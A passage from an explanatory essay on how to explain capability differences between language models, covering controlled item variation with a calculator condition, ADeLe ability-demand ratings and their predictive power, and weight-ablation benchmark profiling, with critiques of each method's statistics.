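|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small numbers, short story | 92% | 88% | 4 | 0.45 |
| Large numbers, short story | 78% | 60% | 18 | 0.86 |
| Small numbers, long story | 75% | 67% | 8 | 0.39 |
| Large numbers, short story, calculator | 88% | 85% | 3 | 0.26 |

P's lead doubles on long stories when measured in percentage points but does not increase when measured in log-odds. An evaluator who had not chosen a scale beforehand could report whichever result was more convenient.

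The most important comparison is between P's lead on large numbers and its lead on long stories, a difference of 10 points. With 200 items in each version, the standard error of that difference would be about 6.4 points if we ignore any pairing, so the difference could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, the evaluator would need about 640 items per version. The evaluator should decide in advance how many items to use and how to handle unreadable answers.

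Changing only one demand is hard. Large numbers take longer to write and are rarer in training text, so Q might be miscopying digits rather than miscalculating. Asking both models to copy the numbers would show how often this happens.

P should also lead on other kinds of arithmetic, such as bare sums, shop receipts and unit conversions. Other models can test the broader claim that differences in arithmetic explain differences on the word-problem benchmark in general. Among thirty models not used in the original comparison, the scores of those that do best on bare sums should fall least when the numbers in the stories get larger. The evaluator makes the prediction before looking at the scores, as with the subtask that Kearns held out.

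### The calculator and results that would refute the claim

Giving both models a calculator largely removes differences in arithmetic, but they still have to read the problem and decide what to calculate. In the imaginary results, P's lead falls from 18 points to 3 with the calculator, which is hard to explain if P is merely a better reader.

Results with the calculator can mislead in two ways. If it brought both models close to 100%, their scores would converge whatever had caused the lead. If Q often typed the wrong sum into it, the lead could survive even though the claim was right. The evaluator should read some of the calculator entries, and also provide the calculator for the long stories with small numbers, where it should make little difference.

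Any of these results, from a test large enough to detect the predicted effect, would count heavily against the claim:

- P's lead is no bigger on large numbers than on small ones.
- Equally hard long stories increase the lead as much as large numbers do.
- P has no lead on bare sums or receipts.
- The lead stays near 18 points when both models use the calculator correctly.

P might still be good at arithmetic after such a result, but arithmetic would be a poor explanation for its lead. If the calculator instead reduced the lead from 18 points to 10, arithmetic would probably explain part of it, and the evaluator would need another explanation for the rest.

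### Rating items by what they demand

Writing several versions of every problem is practical when testing one suspected ability, but slow when testing a dozen. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead rated existing benchmark items by how much each one requires each of many abilities. They call the collection of rated items ADeLe.

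It has 18 scales, which run from 0 (no demand) to 5+. Eleven are for cognitive abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, and five are for kinds of knowledge. The remaining two cover how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would need for it. They are meant to capture familiarity from training and the accumulation of many easy steps, both of which can distort estimates of ability. A separate percentage measures how hard the answer is to guess, and is 75% for a question with four options.

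In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, using a written description of each level with three examples. Five people rated a sample of the items and then worked towards a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with that consensus.

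To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues group the items by their level on that scale and leave out any item rated higher on another scale. They then fit a logistic curve to the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is the level where the curve crosses 50%.

For example, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, estimated from 3,785 items, 62% of which it answered correctly. Repeating the hardest items many times would lower its average score to below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3. Adding other models to the study would not change this ability either, but could change every model's position on an extracted factor.

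However, Zhou and colleagues fitted the curves with an artificial point at level 20, where they assumed a success rate of zero, and they gave this point half the total weight. Some of the strongest models have estimated abilities above 5, the highest level in the data, so these estimates must depend heavily on that point.

The profiles of the 15 models in the study differed in plausible ways. Larger models had more knowledge. Models trained to reason at length were better at logic, working with quantities, picking out relevant information, and understanding other minds. The estimate for understanding other minds came from only about 300 items.

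### Predicting success on new items

If the ratings capture what makes items hard for a model, they should predict which new items it will solve. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a predictor that combines many decision trees, on the 18 ratings and the guessing number. They compared this predictor with a random forest that used numerical summaries of the words in each question, and with a Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the full text.

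The table shows the probability that a predictor ranks an item that the model solved higher than one that it failed, where 0.5 is chance. The averages give more weight to the more accurate of the 15 models.

| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Word summaries | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
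| Items from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings were no better than the fine-tuned model at telling successes from failures, but they were better on new material. Their probabilities were also more realistic, with an average error of about 4 points on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026. In the ADeLe Team's later figures for familiar and new tasks, every model's result is within 0.006 of the preprint's. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same kind of ratings to predict, before a model answers, whether it is likely to go wrong.

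The ratings worked less well for reasoning models on new benchmarks. The figure for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues think the main problems are that the 20 benchmarks miss many combinations of demands and have too few items hard enough to challenge the best models. That shortage is probably worse now, since o1 already solved 84% of the items and newer models are much stronger.

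Good predictions are weaker evidence for the 18 abilities themselves. Zhou and colleagues report that six of the scales predict success almost as well as the full set. The ADeLe Team also found that the initial choice of abilities mattered fairly little, as long as the predictor could select the ones relevant to a particular model and set of tasks. If quite different lists can predict about equally well, good predictions do not show which list is right.

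Zhou and colleagues nevertheless want to use the profiles for causal explanation. If a model has an ability of 2 and an item demands 4, the shortfall would explain the model's failure. But items that demand a lot of one ability tend to demand a lot of others. Ratings for forming abstractions, for instance, correlate above 0.8 with ratings on two other scales, so an item rated 4 for abstraction may be hard for another reason. An evaluator could test the explanation by rewriting the item to demand less abstraction while keeping its other demands the same, then checking whether the model solves it.

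The ratings also suggest that many benchmarks mix abilities. One civil service exam was meant to test logical reasoning, but its items also required considerable competence in nearly every other ability on the list. By the ADeLe Team's count, 9 of 14 benchmarks measured none of the abilities their designers had named. This may be less serious than it sounds, because Zhou and colleagues expect a good test to include items at many levels of an ability. A benchmark can therefore require logical reasoning throughout and still count as a poor measure of it.

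### Disabling part of a model

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, investigated which abilities benchmarks require by damaging the models tested on them. They chose ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning and long-term knowledge, and had o4-mini write 2,000 four-option questions for each. Ten reviewers matched 92.2% of a sample of these questions to the intended ability.

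Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each of a model's weights (its parameters) matters to the questions for ability a:

importance = |∂L/∂θ × θ|

Here θ is the weight and L is the model's loss on the questions. The product approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. For each ability, they set the most important 1.024% of weights to zero, choosing only from the MLP layers, which process each word's representation separately. They did not change the attention layers, which carry information between words.

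Finally, they ran the intact and damaged models on ten benchmarks and calculated an Ability Impact Score:

AIS = (intact score − damaged score) / (intact score − chance score)

If damage lowered a model's accuracy on four-option scheduling puzzles from 74% to 67%, the AIS would be 7/49, or about 0.14, because the model would have lost 14% of its 49-point advantage over guessing. A negative AIS means the model did better after the damage.

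The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B, with Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B as checks. These are some of Llama's scores on GSM8K (school mathematics), LogiQA (logic) and two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP:

| Disabled ability | GSM8K | LogiQA | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term knowledge | 0.091 | −0.010 | 0.266 | 0.109 |
| Semantic relationships | 0.087 | −0.007 | 0.328 | 0.122 |
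| Deductive reasoning | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.047 | 0.092 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | −0.003 | 0.227 | 0.112 |
| Temporal reasoning | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.243 | 0.122 |

Kim and colleagues concluded that most benchmarks draw on several abilities and that programming draws on an especially wide range. They also found that benchmarks with similar labels could differ in the abilities they depended on most. CommonsenseQA depended most on inductive reasoning, while Natural Questions, another test of general knowledge, depended most on spatial and temporal reasoning.

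They interpret the negative scores as a sign that an irrelevant ability can hurt performance, and report that disabling some abilities raised LogiQA accuracy by 1 to 2 points. But by their own formula, an AIS of −0.010 on a four-option test represents a gain of at most about 0.7 points. The gain on WinoGrande, the only other benchmark with negative scores, would be less than 0.1 points, and both gains are small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

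Other published figures don't match either. Disabling contextual recall lowered Llama's score on Natural Questions from 17.9% to 12.0%. The formula gives an AIS of 0.33 for that drop, but the paper lists 0.09. The finding that benchmarks mix abilities agrees with ADeLe's ratings, but the individual scores are not reliable enough to show which ability a benchmark needs most.

### Damage beyond the target

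Weights that matter for one ability may matter for many others too. Disabling the weights labelled "quantitative" lowered Llama's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, less than disabling those for any of five other abilities, including long-term knowledge and analogical reasoning. GSM8K may depend more on understanding the story in each problem than on calculation, or the "quantitative" weights may have little to do with calculation in particular.

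The same doubt applies to MBPP, whose score fell by a similar amount whichever of the ten abilities Kim and colleagues disabled (AIS between 0.09 and 0.13). They take this as evidence that MBPP draws on nearly every ability on their list, but general damage to the model would produce the same pattern, because a single wrong character can break a program.

The question format may have made the damage less specific. All ten sets are multiple choice with four options, so some of the most important weights for every set may be those that Llama uses to pick an option.

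Kim and colleagues showed that their method, which zeroes weights only in the MLP layers, does less damage than zeroing the same share of weights across the whole network, including attention. Zeroing weights across the whole network cut Llama's GSM8K score from 77% to about 10% and produced repetitive nonsense. With their method, the score stayed above 73% and the text remained fluent.

Fluent text does not show that the damage affected only its target, though. One question asked how long a woman walks in five days if she works eight hours a day and walks for five minutes in each hour. The answer is 200 minutes, but a damaged model gave 12,000. It did every multiplication correctly but multiplied the five minutes by the number of minutes in her working day instead of the number of hours, so the error was in setting up the problem.

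The three models' profiles had an average similarity of 0.64, on a scale where 1 means identical. Kim and colleagues stress that every comparison was above 0.5, but two unrelated profiles of ten abilities can easily score higher than that by chance. Shuffling the abilities within each profile would give a fairer baseline than 0.5.

One further control, which Kim and colleagues do not report, would be to zero an equal number of random MLP weights. This would show how much any damage of that size lowers scores. A stricter version would choose weights that are as important for processing ordinary text as the ones originally zeroed. A second control would be to test the damaged models on all ten sets of diagnostic questions. Disabling deduction should lower the deduction score much more than the other nine. If it lowers all ten equally, the label "deduction" is wrong.

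A small drop in score can also mislead. A model that normally relies on the disabled weights could keep its benchmark score if other weights can perform the same function.

### Comparing the three kinds of evidence

Prediction may be enough for someone who only needs a forecast. If ADeLe-style ratings reliably identified which of a firm's scheduling requests Q would get wrong, the firm could send those to a person without knowing whether weak logic or weak attention caused the errors. Prediction is weaker evidence about causes, because anything correlated with the real cause can also predict the errors.

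Controlled variation is better at separating P's arithmetic from its reading, because the evaluator changes one and keeps the other constant. It also works on models whose weights are secret, including most of the best-known ones. But changing an item may alter more than the evaluator intended, as with the digits that Q might miscopy.

Disabling weights gives more direct evidence about what goes on inside a model, if the damage is specific. Arithmetic suits this test because Freiesleben counts addition among the few operations for which researchers have found internal mechanisms. An evaluator with access to P's weights could disable those that matter most for bare sums. If P then fell from 78% to 55% on large numbers but only from 75% to 72% on long stories, and disabling random weights lowered each score by about 3 points, this would be strong evidence that P uses the targeted weights to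 calculate.

Even that result would not explain why P leads Q. Both models have to calculate to solve word problems, so disabling arithmetic would lower P's score even if the two were equally good at it. Explaining the lead requires making the models equally good at arithmetic and measuring how much of the lead remains. Giving both models the calculator nearly does this without changing their weights.
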